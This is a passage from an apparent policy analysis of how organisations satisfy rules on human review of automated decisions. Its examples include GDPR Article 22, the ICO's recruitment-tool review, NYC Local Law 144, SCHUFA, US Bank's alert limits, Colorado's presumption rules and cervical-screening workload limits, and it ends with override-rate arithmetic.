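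The Digital Services Act has not solved this problem. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Snapchat's database records show about 1.76 million actions that followed notices of illegal content for the second half of 2025, but its transparency report shows 2,961. X reported receiving no cases from out-of-court dispute bodies between October 2024 and March 2025, but HateAid had brought two cases against X in that period, and one of the bodies told HateAid it had forwarded its case to X.

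Platforms also still separate reports about their own rules from reports about illegal content, and the Act's duties to confirm a notice, decide it promptly and disclose automation apply only to the latter. On Facebook, HateAid needed five clicks to report a threat as a breach of the platform's rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. In a user survey by das NETTZ, another German organisation, people abandoned 27% of their reports through the channel for illegal content, and platforms do not have to review or count abandoned reports.

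## Changing what counts as an automated decision

A review rule covers only the decisions that fit its definition, so an organisation can also comply by keeping its decisions outside that definition. It can call the software's output a recommendation, leave the final step to another organisation, or adjust the software so that fewer cases reach a reviewer. None of these methods requires a false record, unlike robo-signing or entering the wrong automation label in a moderation database. The welfare office in the first example complied this way when it reclassified 800 refusals as routine checks.

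### "Solely" automated decisions

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may make a significant decision about someone "solely" by automated means only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the outcome. On a literal reading, the organisation can avoid all of these requirements by having a clerk approve every result.

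European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they adopted in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a commentary by the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes their warning that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies software-generated profiles and has no influence on the result. If the system in effect makes a recommendation, and a person takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision falls outside Article 22. Decisions made with the same software can therefore fall inside or outside Article 22, depending on what the clerk does before pressing "approve".

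To tell the two apart, the AEPD suggests checking much the same conditions as Duke Health, such as authority, knowledge and time, and also whether the reviewer can disagree without suffering for it. Its example of too little time is someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or 21 pages a minute. An inspector can check most of these conditions from job descriptions and workloads, without knowing which decisions were wrong.

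*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR, for making fully automated decisions about drivers and failing to tell them about the automation. Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and permanently closed some accounts with low ratings. Uber is appealing, and maintains that people take part in these decisions today. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already ruled for several drivers who lost their accounts, and it treated the role of Uber's staff as little more than symbolic.

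### British employers and "decision support"

The United Kingdom has written the regulators' warning into its version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

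Under the same Act, an organisation may now make most solely automated decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it before a human. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British employer therefore gains less from a nominal reviewer than it did before, though it can still save the cost of the safeguards.

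In 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reviewed how employers use automated recruitment tools. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that review, reports that most employers regarded their tools as decision support. Typically, the software scored each candidate's answers, and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people for the next stage by hand. The employers argued that this was meaningful human involvement. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

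In the ICO's case study, software marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejection of the red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

An employer's records could easily hide this. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and the software marks 100 green, 200 amber and 700 red. The manager spends five minutes on each green candidate, one minute on each amber and three seconds on each red. The log would show 1,000 human reviews averaging 44 seconds, although 70% of the applicants got only three seconds each. The manager also spends too little time on the red candidates to catch unfair rejections. An interviewer will probably notice if the software scored a weak candidate too highly,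 but nobody is likely to find out if it scored a good candidate too low.

The chapter gives no figures for how often managers did this, but it cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

Employers also have experts help design the scoring. The ICO does not count this as human involvement in the decision, because it happens before anyone applies and cannot change the result for a particular candidate. The ICO says employers can either have a person really involved in the decision about every candidate or provide the Article 22C safeguards. An employer with 700 red scores may well find the safeguards cheaper than reading 700 applications properly, and the safeguards would at least give a rejected candidate a way to object.

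### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly "bias audit", which compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, publish the results, and notify candidates. It does not require human review, but whether it applies depends on how much a human contributes. A tool counts only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's consumer agency, the DCWP, lists this element in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

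The agency's 2023 rule defined that phrase narrowly. A tool met the definition if the employer relied on its score alone, gave the score more weight than any other criterion, or used it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer that weighted the score and a manager's rating equally could argue that it did none of these.

When a software score and a manager's rating are averaged with equal weights, the one that varies more has more influence on the ranking. Suppose the software's scores are spread widely between 0 and 10, while the manager gives nearly everyone a 7 or an 8. One candidate gets a 9 from the software and a 7 from the manager, for an average of 8. Another gets a 3 and an 8, for an average of 5.5. The manager preferred the second candidate, but the first ranks well ahead. The candidate with the higher software score will win almost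 every comparison where the manager's ratings differ by only a point.

Nobody outside the company can see these weights. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, and counts only 19 published audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices the law requires for candidates. By early November 2024, the number of public audits in the city had grown to at least 116, still few for so many employers.

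The title *Null Compliance* refers to how hard it is to interpret a missing audit. The employer may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition because its managers use their own judgement, or may not use such a tool at all. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers gave up the tools because of the law. The 373 employers without a published audit may therefore not all be evading it.

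The city did not find out which explanation applied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the consumer agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". A summary of the audit reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the agency had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Those are the employers that had treated the law as not applying to them, rightly or wrongly. The title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits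 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* indicates that the city has promised improvements.

### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

An organisation can also avoid making an automated decision by buying the result from someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how its scoring worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

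If the EU's Court of Justice had accepted this, Article 22 would have given the woman no useful protection against either the lender or SCHUFA, especially if the lender had a clerk sign the refusal. The lender had made a decision it could not have explained, because it did not know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA did know, but said it had not decided anything.

The court ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The credit agency must then have a legal ground for the automated decision and explain the logic behind it. Involving a clerk at the bank no longer removes the applicant's protection, because the agency has already made the automated decision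 without human involvement.

The ruling does not define "strongly". Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses everybody below a cut-off, while the other also examines payslips and bank statements and often lends to people with low scores. The same calculation is an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but probably not about the second's. The agency depends on its customers to tell it how they use its scores, and both sides would benefit from describing the score as one factor among several. A regulator could test that description by asking each bank how many people with low scores it had accepted.

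Later cases about credit have mostly concerned explanations. In February 2025 the same court ruled on a dispute between another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month (case C-203/22). The court held that she has a right to an intelligible explanation of how the agency used her data to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. If the agency claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or judge, who weighs its interests against hers.

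Also in 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit, and the company had not properly explained the decisions when the customers asked. Explanations make it harder for a scoring company and a lender to avoid responsibility by dividing the work between them, although they do not show whether a clerk examined the file. A customer who learns that her score fell because of a debt she has already paid can point out the mistake to both companies.

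### US Bank's limits on alerts

If a rule requires people to examine every case that the software flags, the number of flags determines how many cases they examine. American banks, for example, must watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government. Software raises an alert when a transaction crosses a threshold, and the bank's investigators examine the alerts. If the thresholds are too high, the investigators can examine every alert and still miss most of the suspicious activity.

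In February 2018, US Bank agreed to pay $613 million in penalties to federal prosecutors and banking regulators. According to the prosecutors, between 2009 and 2014 the bank limited the number of alerts based on how many investigators it employed, instead of setting the thresholds according to risk, and hid this from its main regulator. This kept the number of alerts, the denominator of the review rate, low enough for staff to examine nearly all of them.

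US Bank knew that the limits were causing it to miss suspicious transactions, because its staff had tested them. They sampled transactions just below the thresholds and investigated them as though the software had raised an alert. In one year about a quarter of these samples led to a report to the government, a strong sign that the thresholds were too high. The bank did not lower the thresholds, and in 2012 it stopped the tests. After it changed its system, it reviewed six months of earlier transactions, which produced about 24,000 additional alerts and more than 2,100 reports.

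As the earlier model showed, it can be better to examine fewer cases properly. If US Bank had been unable to change its staffing, giving investigators the riskiest transactions first would have made sense. But the law required an adequate programme, and the bank could have hired more people. Limiting the number of alerts hid the shortage from the regulator by preventing a visible backlog. Only the tests below the threshold gave any information about what the investigators were missing.

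In 2020 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. It said both his subordinates and regulators had warned him about the limits. Managers may care more about personal penalties like this one than about fines that shareholders pay.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Under most of these rules, an employer can claim that a person made the decision, and a regulator or rejected applicant must find evidence that the person did nothing. Colorado has shifted this burden. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under rules the state's Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026, a score that the decision-maker has seen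 is presumed to have had this influence unless the employer shows otherwise.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted rules, including an example. In the example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The rules presume that the score influenced her, but she can probably rebut this presumption if she has evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

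The evidence must concern the person who decided. The employer can show that this person independently reviewed substantial information besides the score, and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. It can also point to a decision that went against the software's output. The time requirement is new. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two versions of the presumption for comment, and neither mentioned time. An employer whose manager rejected 700 people in 35 minutes would now find it very hard to rebut the presumption.

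Both August versions also applied the presumption only if the decision matched the output. Staney's account of the adopted rule does not include that condition. In that account, the presumption applies if the employer reviewed a score or recommendation about a person before or during the decision, and a mismatch between the decision and the output is evidence for rebutting the presumption.

Besides hiring, the presumption covers education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, including public benefits. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, the law applies to businesses and non-profit organisations of any size. But it excludes content moderation, fraud prevention and controls against money laundering, so it would not have helped with the platforms' records or US Bank's alerts.

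An employer that fails to rebut the presumption takes on several duties, but the failure is not itself discrimination. The employer must give notice that it uses the tool, explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days and let her correct wrong data. She can also ask for a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not default to it. However, the employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it can dispute the meaning of that phrase too.

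### The case for narrow definitions

Business groups objected to the presumption while the rules were in draft. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". It would cover a trained reviewer who studies the evidence and independently reaches the same answer as the software, so employers would have less reason to pay for review.

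The arithmetic supports Crenshaw's point about agreement. The clerk in the earlier example, who was right 90% of the time beside software that was right 98% of the time, would agree with it in 88.4% of cases without ever looking at its output. Someone who approves everything would agree in 100%. A single matching decision is therefore very little evidence of whether the reviewer made it independently or just approved the software's output. Other evidence is needed, and the employer can produce it far more easily than a rejected applicant, who never sees the manager's notes.

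The concern about incentives is harder to answer. An employer whose managers examine the candidates can stay exempt if it keeps records. An employer whose managers do so only sometimes may decide that, since it will have to send the notices anyway, it should drop the reviews and save the managers' time. Whether this is worse for applicants depends on how many errors the managers were catching.

Employers also worry about following different rules in each state. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked Colorado to exempt general-purpose AI tools whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output. It pointed to California, whose regulations cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a tool falls outside those regulations if a person knows how to interpret the output,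 analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is stricter than CCIA's proposal, which would have exempted the Polish system because its clerks could change a profile, even though they hardly ever did.

A narrow definition does spare small employers the cost of notices for tools that hardly matter, and it avoids driving them away from tools that might be fairer than an unaided manager, as seems to have happened in New York. Colorado accepted part of this argument. In August its Department of Law had asked whether the law should exempt an output only if its effect was "trifling", or also if other factors played a significantly larger role. The department chose the more lenient standard in its October draft, which Crenshaw welcomed in comments. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, had asked for stronger rules.

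Even the adopted rules leave employers some room to redefine what they do. The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer and do not produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. A vendor could replace its score with a written summary that puts one candidate's achievements first and another's employment gaps first. A regulator might well call that an inference, but would have to read the summaries to notice it. Employers could also have every manager confirm on a standard form that they reviewed the candidate independently, or overrule the software in a few unimportant cases to create evidence of independent review.

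Evidence of how well the presumption works may take some time to appear. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and an employer has 60 days to correct a violation. Staney reports that, in a challenge by the AI company xAI, a court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

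## Numeric review rules in US cervical screening

Few of the rules described so far state how much checking a person must do. Since the 1990s, however, American laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have had to recheck at least 10% of the cases they call negative, and nobody may examine more than 100 slides a day. When the rules were new, a person searched the whole slide under a microscope. Software now does much of the searching, which has changed what the numbers measure.

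In a Pap test, a doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A trained screener, called a cytotechnologist, looks for cells that are cancerous or might become so. If she finds any, a pathologist has to confirm the result, but otherwise the laboratory usually reports a negative result without a pathologist seeing the slide. Any abnormal cells she missed may then go unnoticed until the woman's next test, which can be years away.

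### The 1987 reports and the federal rules

In November 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported on several women harmed by false negative Pap tests. Screeners at some of the laboratories involved read about 200 slides a day or more (Birdsong, 2012, *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*). Some laboratories at the time paid screeners by the case or gave them quotas of more than 200 slides (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and detailed regulations followed in 1992.

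The limit of 100 slides applies to any 24-hour period, and a screener must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. If she screens for only four hours, her limit is 50. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, points out that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule by reading it in four minutes. The number 100 came from expert opinion, and Birdsong says there was no robust data to base it on.

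The regulation, *Laboratory Requirements*, prohibits using the limit as "an individual's performance target". A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on the screener's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. Bredt estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit of 100. This is one inspector's impression, but it suggests most laboratories treated the legal maximum as the default.

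For the 10% recheck, a supervisor or an experienced screener re-examines the slides before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory picks the cases at random and must include some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. The first screener should not know which slides the laboratory will pick, so she can't examine those more carefully than the rest.

Rechecks also count towards the rechecker's limit. Suppose ten screeners read 100 slides each and call 950 of the 1,000 negative. Rechecking 10% of the negatives, or 95 slides, uses up nearly all of an eleventh person's limit for the day. Without this rule, the laboratory could give those 95 slides to someone who had already read 100 that day. However, technical supervisors, usually pathologists, need not count slides that someone else has already examined.

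### What a 10% recheck can reveal

Suppose a screener reads 10,000 slides a year, of which 500 (5%) are abnormal, and misses 10% of the abnormal ones. She calls 9,550 slides negative, including 50 by mistake. A random 10% recheck covers 955 of the negative slides and should include about five of her mistakes. If the rechecker finds 80% of these, the laboratory learns of about four a year. For a colleague with the same workload who misses 20% of abnormal slides, it would learn of about eight.

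The laboratory wants to notice the colleague, so it investigates anyone with eight or more findings in a year. But the number of findings varies by chance. If the average is *λ*, the Poisson distribution gives

chance of exactly *k* findings = *λ*ᵏ × exp(−*λ*) ÷ *k*!

The better screener, who averages four a year, reaches the alarm threshold of eight in about 5% of years. The worse screener, who averages eight, stays below it in about 45% of years. If the laboratory lowers the threshold to six, the worse screener stays below it in 19% of years, but the better screener reaches it in 21%.

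The assumption that rechecks find 80% of mistakes is probably too generous. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001) warn in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* that rechecks miss too many abnormal slides to be a good way to calculate a laboratory's error rate. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) use an estimate of 30% from that study in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*. The table shows how this changes the example, and how much a longer record or a quick look at every negative slide would help.

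| Method | Average findings, better screener | Average findings, worse screener | Alarm at | Better screener flagged | Worse screener passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% recheck for one year, finds 80% | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5% | 45% |
| 10% recheck for one year, finds 30% | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 7% | 65% |
| 10% recheck for three years, finds 80% | 12 | 24 | 18 | 6% | 9% |
| Quick look at all negatives for one year, finds 30% | 15 | 30 | 22 | 5% | 5% |

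Three years of rechecks distinguish the two screeners fairly well, but by then the worse one has missed 300 abnormal slides. The number of mistakes found also depends on the rechecker. If he finds only 40% of them, the worse screener averages four findings and looks like the better one. A laboratory with careless rechecks will therefore seem to have accurate screeners, even though every recheck was done and every record is true.

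In 2013 a member of the public told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that the 10% recheck was "statistically worthless" because cervical cancer is so rare. In its *Comments and Responses to 60-day Federal register Notice*, CDC replied that it agreed with all the comments, but it was answering a long letter about a planned survey, so this was hardly an official judgment of the rule. "Worthless" also goes too far, because a screener who missed half of all abnormal slides would average 20 findings and almost certainly be flagged. The chance of a recheck may also make all screeners more careful.

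The recheck does little to protect patients directly, though. It catches 8% of the better screener's mistakes, or 3% if rechecks find only 30% of the mistakes they should. At 4.8 minutes per slide, the 955 rechecks of her slides take about 76 hours, or 19 hours for each mistake found.

By 1999, all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England instead took a quick second look at every slide that a screener had called normal or inadequate. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, reports that experts preferred this to a full recheck of 10% because it was as good at preventing false negatives. At 60 seconds per slide, the quick looks would take 159 hours in the example, about twice as long as the American method. The earlier model of limited attention suggests that quick looks suit slides better than benefit files.

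For 16 months, screeners at a hospital laboratory in Montreal spent 45 to 90 seconds looking at each of 51,792 routine smears before a colleague screened it normally. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how the laboratory used the results to estimate how many abnormal slides each person missed.

### How many mistakes rechecks find

The example assumes that about 0.4% of rechecked slides are abnormal. Real random rechecks have given similar figures. CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* collects studies in which a teaching laboratory found problems in 0.2% of 2,124 slides and an independent laboratory with 15 years of random samples found them in roughly 0.3% to 0.7%. But when two university medical centres rechecked 19,474 consecutive slides, they reclassified 2% as precancerous, which implied that the first readers had missed 30% of such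 cases.

A state laboratory compared several ways of choosing slides for review. It found mistakes in 0.7% of a random sample, 1.5% of slides from a high-risk group, and 13.6% of earlier slides from women whose later tests showed cancer or a serious precancerous change. Federal rules also require a laboratory that diagnoses such a condition to re-examine the woman's negative slides from the previous five years. This finds mistakes efficiently, but only after the disease has developed.

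Targeted rechecks can also work before anyone falls ill. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) describes a laboratory that divided its 11 sources of slides by how often their tests were abnormal. It rechecked every negative slide from sources where more than 20% of tests were abnormal, and 5% of the negatives from the rest. The targeted rechecks found a false negative fraction of 5.9%, compared with 3% for rechecks of a random 10% of negatives.

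However, targeted rechecks are worse for judging screeners. Someone who reads many slides from a high-risk clinic will miss more abnormal slides than an equally skilled colleague because she sees more of them. The laboratory has to adjust for this or keep a separate random sample.

The best target can also change as medicine changes. Many laboratories recheck negative slides from women who have tested positive for high-risk types of HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. In *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, Narkcham and Thrall (2021) examined 3,618 such rechecks with follow-up biopsies and concluded that the practice now finds little. This is likely because tests for the most dangerous types already identify many of the women who need further examination.

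Laboratories disagree on who counts as high-risk. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports on a survey by the College of American Pathologists, with data from its 2022 programme. Of 492 laboratories, 78.5% counted women with an untreated abnormal test in the previous year as high-risk, and 67.3% counted women with a recent abnormal biopsy. To judge their screeners, 88.5% of the laboratories that answered recorded how often a pathologist disagreed with them. This measure takes little extra work because pathologists must look at abnormal slides anyway. But it mainly checks for false alarms and wrong grades, since most slides that a screener wrongly calls negative never reach a pathologist.

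### How a slide became half a slide

In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view. The screener looks at these through a microscope. If she sees nothing abnormal, she can call the slide negative without examining the rest of it. Otherwise she has to review the whole slide by hand. A competing system, approved in 2008, shows ten fields.

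Looking at 22 fields takes less time than searching a whole slide, so the FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day on the first system and 170 on the second. In *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, Faison (2012) explains that analysts set these limits by taking high hourly screening rates from the manufacturers' trials and multiplying them by eight, without allowing for breaks. They excluded days of less than four hours and data from screeners whose accuracy had fallen. This is a defensible way to find the fastest pace at which someone can stay accurate, but it is little help in estimating what most people can sustain. According to Elsheikh and colleagues, the highest daily average in the ThinPrep trial, 230 slides, came from a person who screened for only 4.5 hours a day.

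The instructions were also unclear about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. Suppose a screener reviews only the fields on 60 slides, and reviews both the fields and the full slide on another 60. If every slide counts as half because the machine was involved, her total is 60. If a slide that gets a full review counts as one, her total is 90. If that slide counts as one and a half, because the field review is added to the full review, her total is 120, which is over the limit of 100.

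Inspectors also disagreed about how to count slides. Inspectors from the College of American Pathologists accepted up to 200 slides if the laboratory kept separate records for the machine, Paxton reports. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rules, counted differently. In 2009 CMS asked the FDA to settle the question.

In July 2010, the FDA set out how to count slides toward a maximum of 100 a day. Looking at the fields alone counts as half a slide, a full review as one, and both together as one and a half. Faison explains how the FDA arrived at these weights. Screeners in the ThinPrep trial fully reviewed 22% of slides. If a full review takes 4.8 minutes and a screener gets through 200 slides in an eight-hour day, looking at the fields takes about 1.35 minutes, or 0.28 of the time for a full review. The FDA rounded this up to 0.5 because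 that was simpler and safer.

Under the new count, a screener who fully reviews a share *r* of her slides can read at most

slides per day = 100 ÷ (0.5 + *r*)

With the trial's rate of 22%, this gives 139 slides instead of the earlier 200. She can still reach 200 only if she never orders a full review. The weights make sense as a measure of time. But when she is under pressure to finish more slides, they give her a reason to ignore doubtful cells, since each full review uses as much of her allowance as two more slides. Some critics told Bredt that a slide with both reviews should count as one, so that screeners are not penalised for finding something.

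There is no sign that the laboratories that counted generously before 2010 were cheating. Their instructions were unclear, and official inspectors could not agree either. Bredt said that when he found a breach with his calculator, the laboratory was always completely surprised. He blamed record forms that showed the daily total but did not adjust it for the hours worked.

### Workload and missed disease

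Elsheikh and colleagues tested how fast screeners could work with the ThinPrep system before they became less accurate. Three screeners at a laboratory in Indianapolis read 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They began at their usual speed, then worked as fast as they felt was safe, and finally tried to go about 15% faster than that. Colleagues rechecked every slide.

| Average for the three screeners | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
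|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The drop in abnormal findings was statistically significant, though the paper's figures for each screener add up to a slightly smaller drop, to 8.6%. The rise in false negatives was not significant unless the rechecks missed most of the errors. The study was small, and the screeners may have taken less care because they knew someone would recheck all their slides.

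The screeners would probably not have broken the law. By the FDA's later count, their average rose from about 66 slides a day to about 83. In the last phase they worked on slides for 6.7 hours a day, which put their legal limit at about 84 slides.

Managers had told the screeners that the higher speed was expected but that there was no quota. In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had set themselves one anyway. Two used timers. The screeners stopped glancing outside the 22 fields, ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them review the whole slide, and thought less about the patients. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

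A similar study of the competing system, also with three screeners, had similar results, according to Elsheikh's summary in CAP Today. A research review that Elsheikh (2012) presented to federal advisers found that workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103 slides, screeners who used the ThinPrep system consistently found more serious disease than those who worked by hand. The software therefore seems to help as long as laboratories do not use all the time it saves to read more slides.

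In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that screeners who use these systems average no more than 70 slides and seven hours of screening a day. The regulation had directed laboratories for two decades not to use the legal maximum as a productivity target. The federal advisory committee urged the same in 2012 but did not adopt a new number, according to CDC's *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Assessment and Measure* (2013).

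The CDC then timed 102 screeners at work. Gutierrez (2016) reports in *Cytology Workload Issues* that a typical full review took close to the 4.8 minutes implied by the old limit. Gutierrez, then at the FDA, proposed that the software give each screener her own weights, based on her performance over the previous few weeks. This would suit naturally quick screeners. But if the weights followed speed alone, a screener who rushed would get a higher limit, which would let her rush more. Gutierrez suggested limiting this problem by keeping the weights within a range taken from the CDC's data.

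### AI systems since 2024

With the newest systems, screeners review most slides on a monitor instead of under a microscope. Hologic's Genius system photographs the slide, which can hold up to 100,000 cells, and an AI picks out the most suspicious ones. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, screeners see a gallery of 30 small images and can open another 30. They must look at the whole gallery, and can also move around the full image or fetch the glass slide if they are unsure.

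Each of these reviews still counts as half a slide, so the limit is 200 in an eight-hour day, or 144 seconds each. In a study by Murphy and co-authors, reviews took an average of 70.1 seconds, compared with 138 on the older ThinPrep system, and agreement with the final diagnosis was similar. At 70.1 seconds each, 200 reviews would take less than four hours, so the rule now gives screeners more time than they seem to need. This also gives manufacturers a reason to ask that each review count as less than half a slide.

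Hologic's trial suggests that AI-assisted review can be better than manual review. In *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), screeners and pathologists at four laboratories read 1,994 slides by each method. They detected 81.5% of cases with serious precancerous changes or cancer with the AI, compared with 74.0% manually. They also raised more false alarms with the AI, and at one laboratory they found fewer abnormal slides with it than without it.

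About 36% of the slides in the trial were abnormal, compared with about 7% in the trial of the older ThinPrep system. Detection may be lower in everyday use, where abnormal slides are rarer, because rare targets are easier to miss. Birdsong had already warned in 2012 that HPV vaccination could lower detection by making abnormal slides rarer.

Hologic also found almost no relationship between speed and accuracy among the trial's 12 screeners, whose median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. This does not contradict the Indianapolis study, because Hologic compared different people, and the fast ones may have been more skilled. Elsheikh and colleagues tested the same people at different speeds, which better shows what happens when a laboratory asks its staff to hurry.

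A screener can't find a cell that the AI left out of the gallery unless she searches the full image. In a separate test with 30 abnormal slides, three screeners found at least one abnormal cell in the gallery every time, so the AI may rarely leave out all of a slide's abnormal cells. But if it did, rechecking the same gallery would not reveal the omission.

British laboratories may soon face the same questions. The Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS, 2026) estimates that AI could cut the time for reviewing and reporting slides by around 69%. This figure comes from modelling and still needs confirmation in real laboratories, according to the British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology*.

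American regulators are still adapting rules written for glass slides. The law requires screening on a certified laboratory's premises, and in March 2026 CMS stopped tolerating remote review of digital images, according to CAP's *CMS action on remote sign-out raises questions. Here are the answers*. The American Society for Clinical Pathology disputes the agency's reading of the law and has asked it to reconsider (ASCP, 2026).

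New York has long capped screeners at 80 Pap slides a day, which is stricter than the federal limit. A laboratory director can raise the cap to 96, but only for a screener with a record of accuracy. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the general maximum to 100 and removing this exception. Directors would still have to base each screener's limit on performance. If they follow the practice Bredt described, nearly every screener's limit will be 100.

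## Measuring whether review changes outcomes

Finding out what a reviewer missed takes a lot of work, as rechecking slides shows. Most organisations already have evidence that takes less work to examine. Their logs record when a reviewer disagreed with the software, how long she had the file open, whether a later appeal succeeded and, if two people looked at the case, whether they agreed. An inspector can calculate an indicator from each of these records, but an organisation can improve all four indicators without reviewing cases any better.

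### Override rate

The override rate mixes corrections of wrong outputs with mistaken changes to correct ones. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override,

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose one agency's software is wrong 2% of the time, and its careful reviewers catch 90% of the errors and wrongly override 0.2% of the correct outputs. Their override rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.002, or about 2%. Another agency's software is wrong 10% of the time, and its careless reviewers catch 10% of the errors and wrongly override 1.1% of the correct outputs. Their override rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.011, also about 2%.

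| Per 100,000 decisions | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors corrected | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 196 | 990 |
| Total overrides | 1,996 | 1,990 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 396 | 9,990 |

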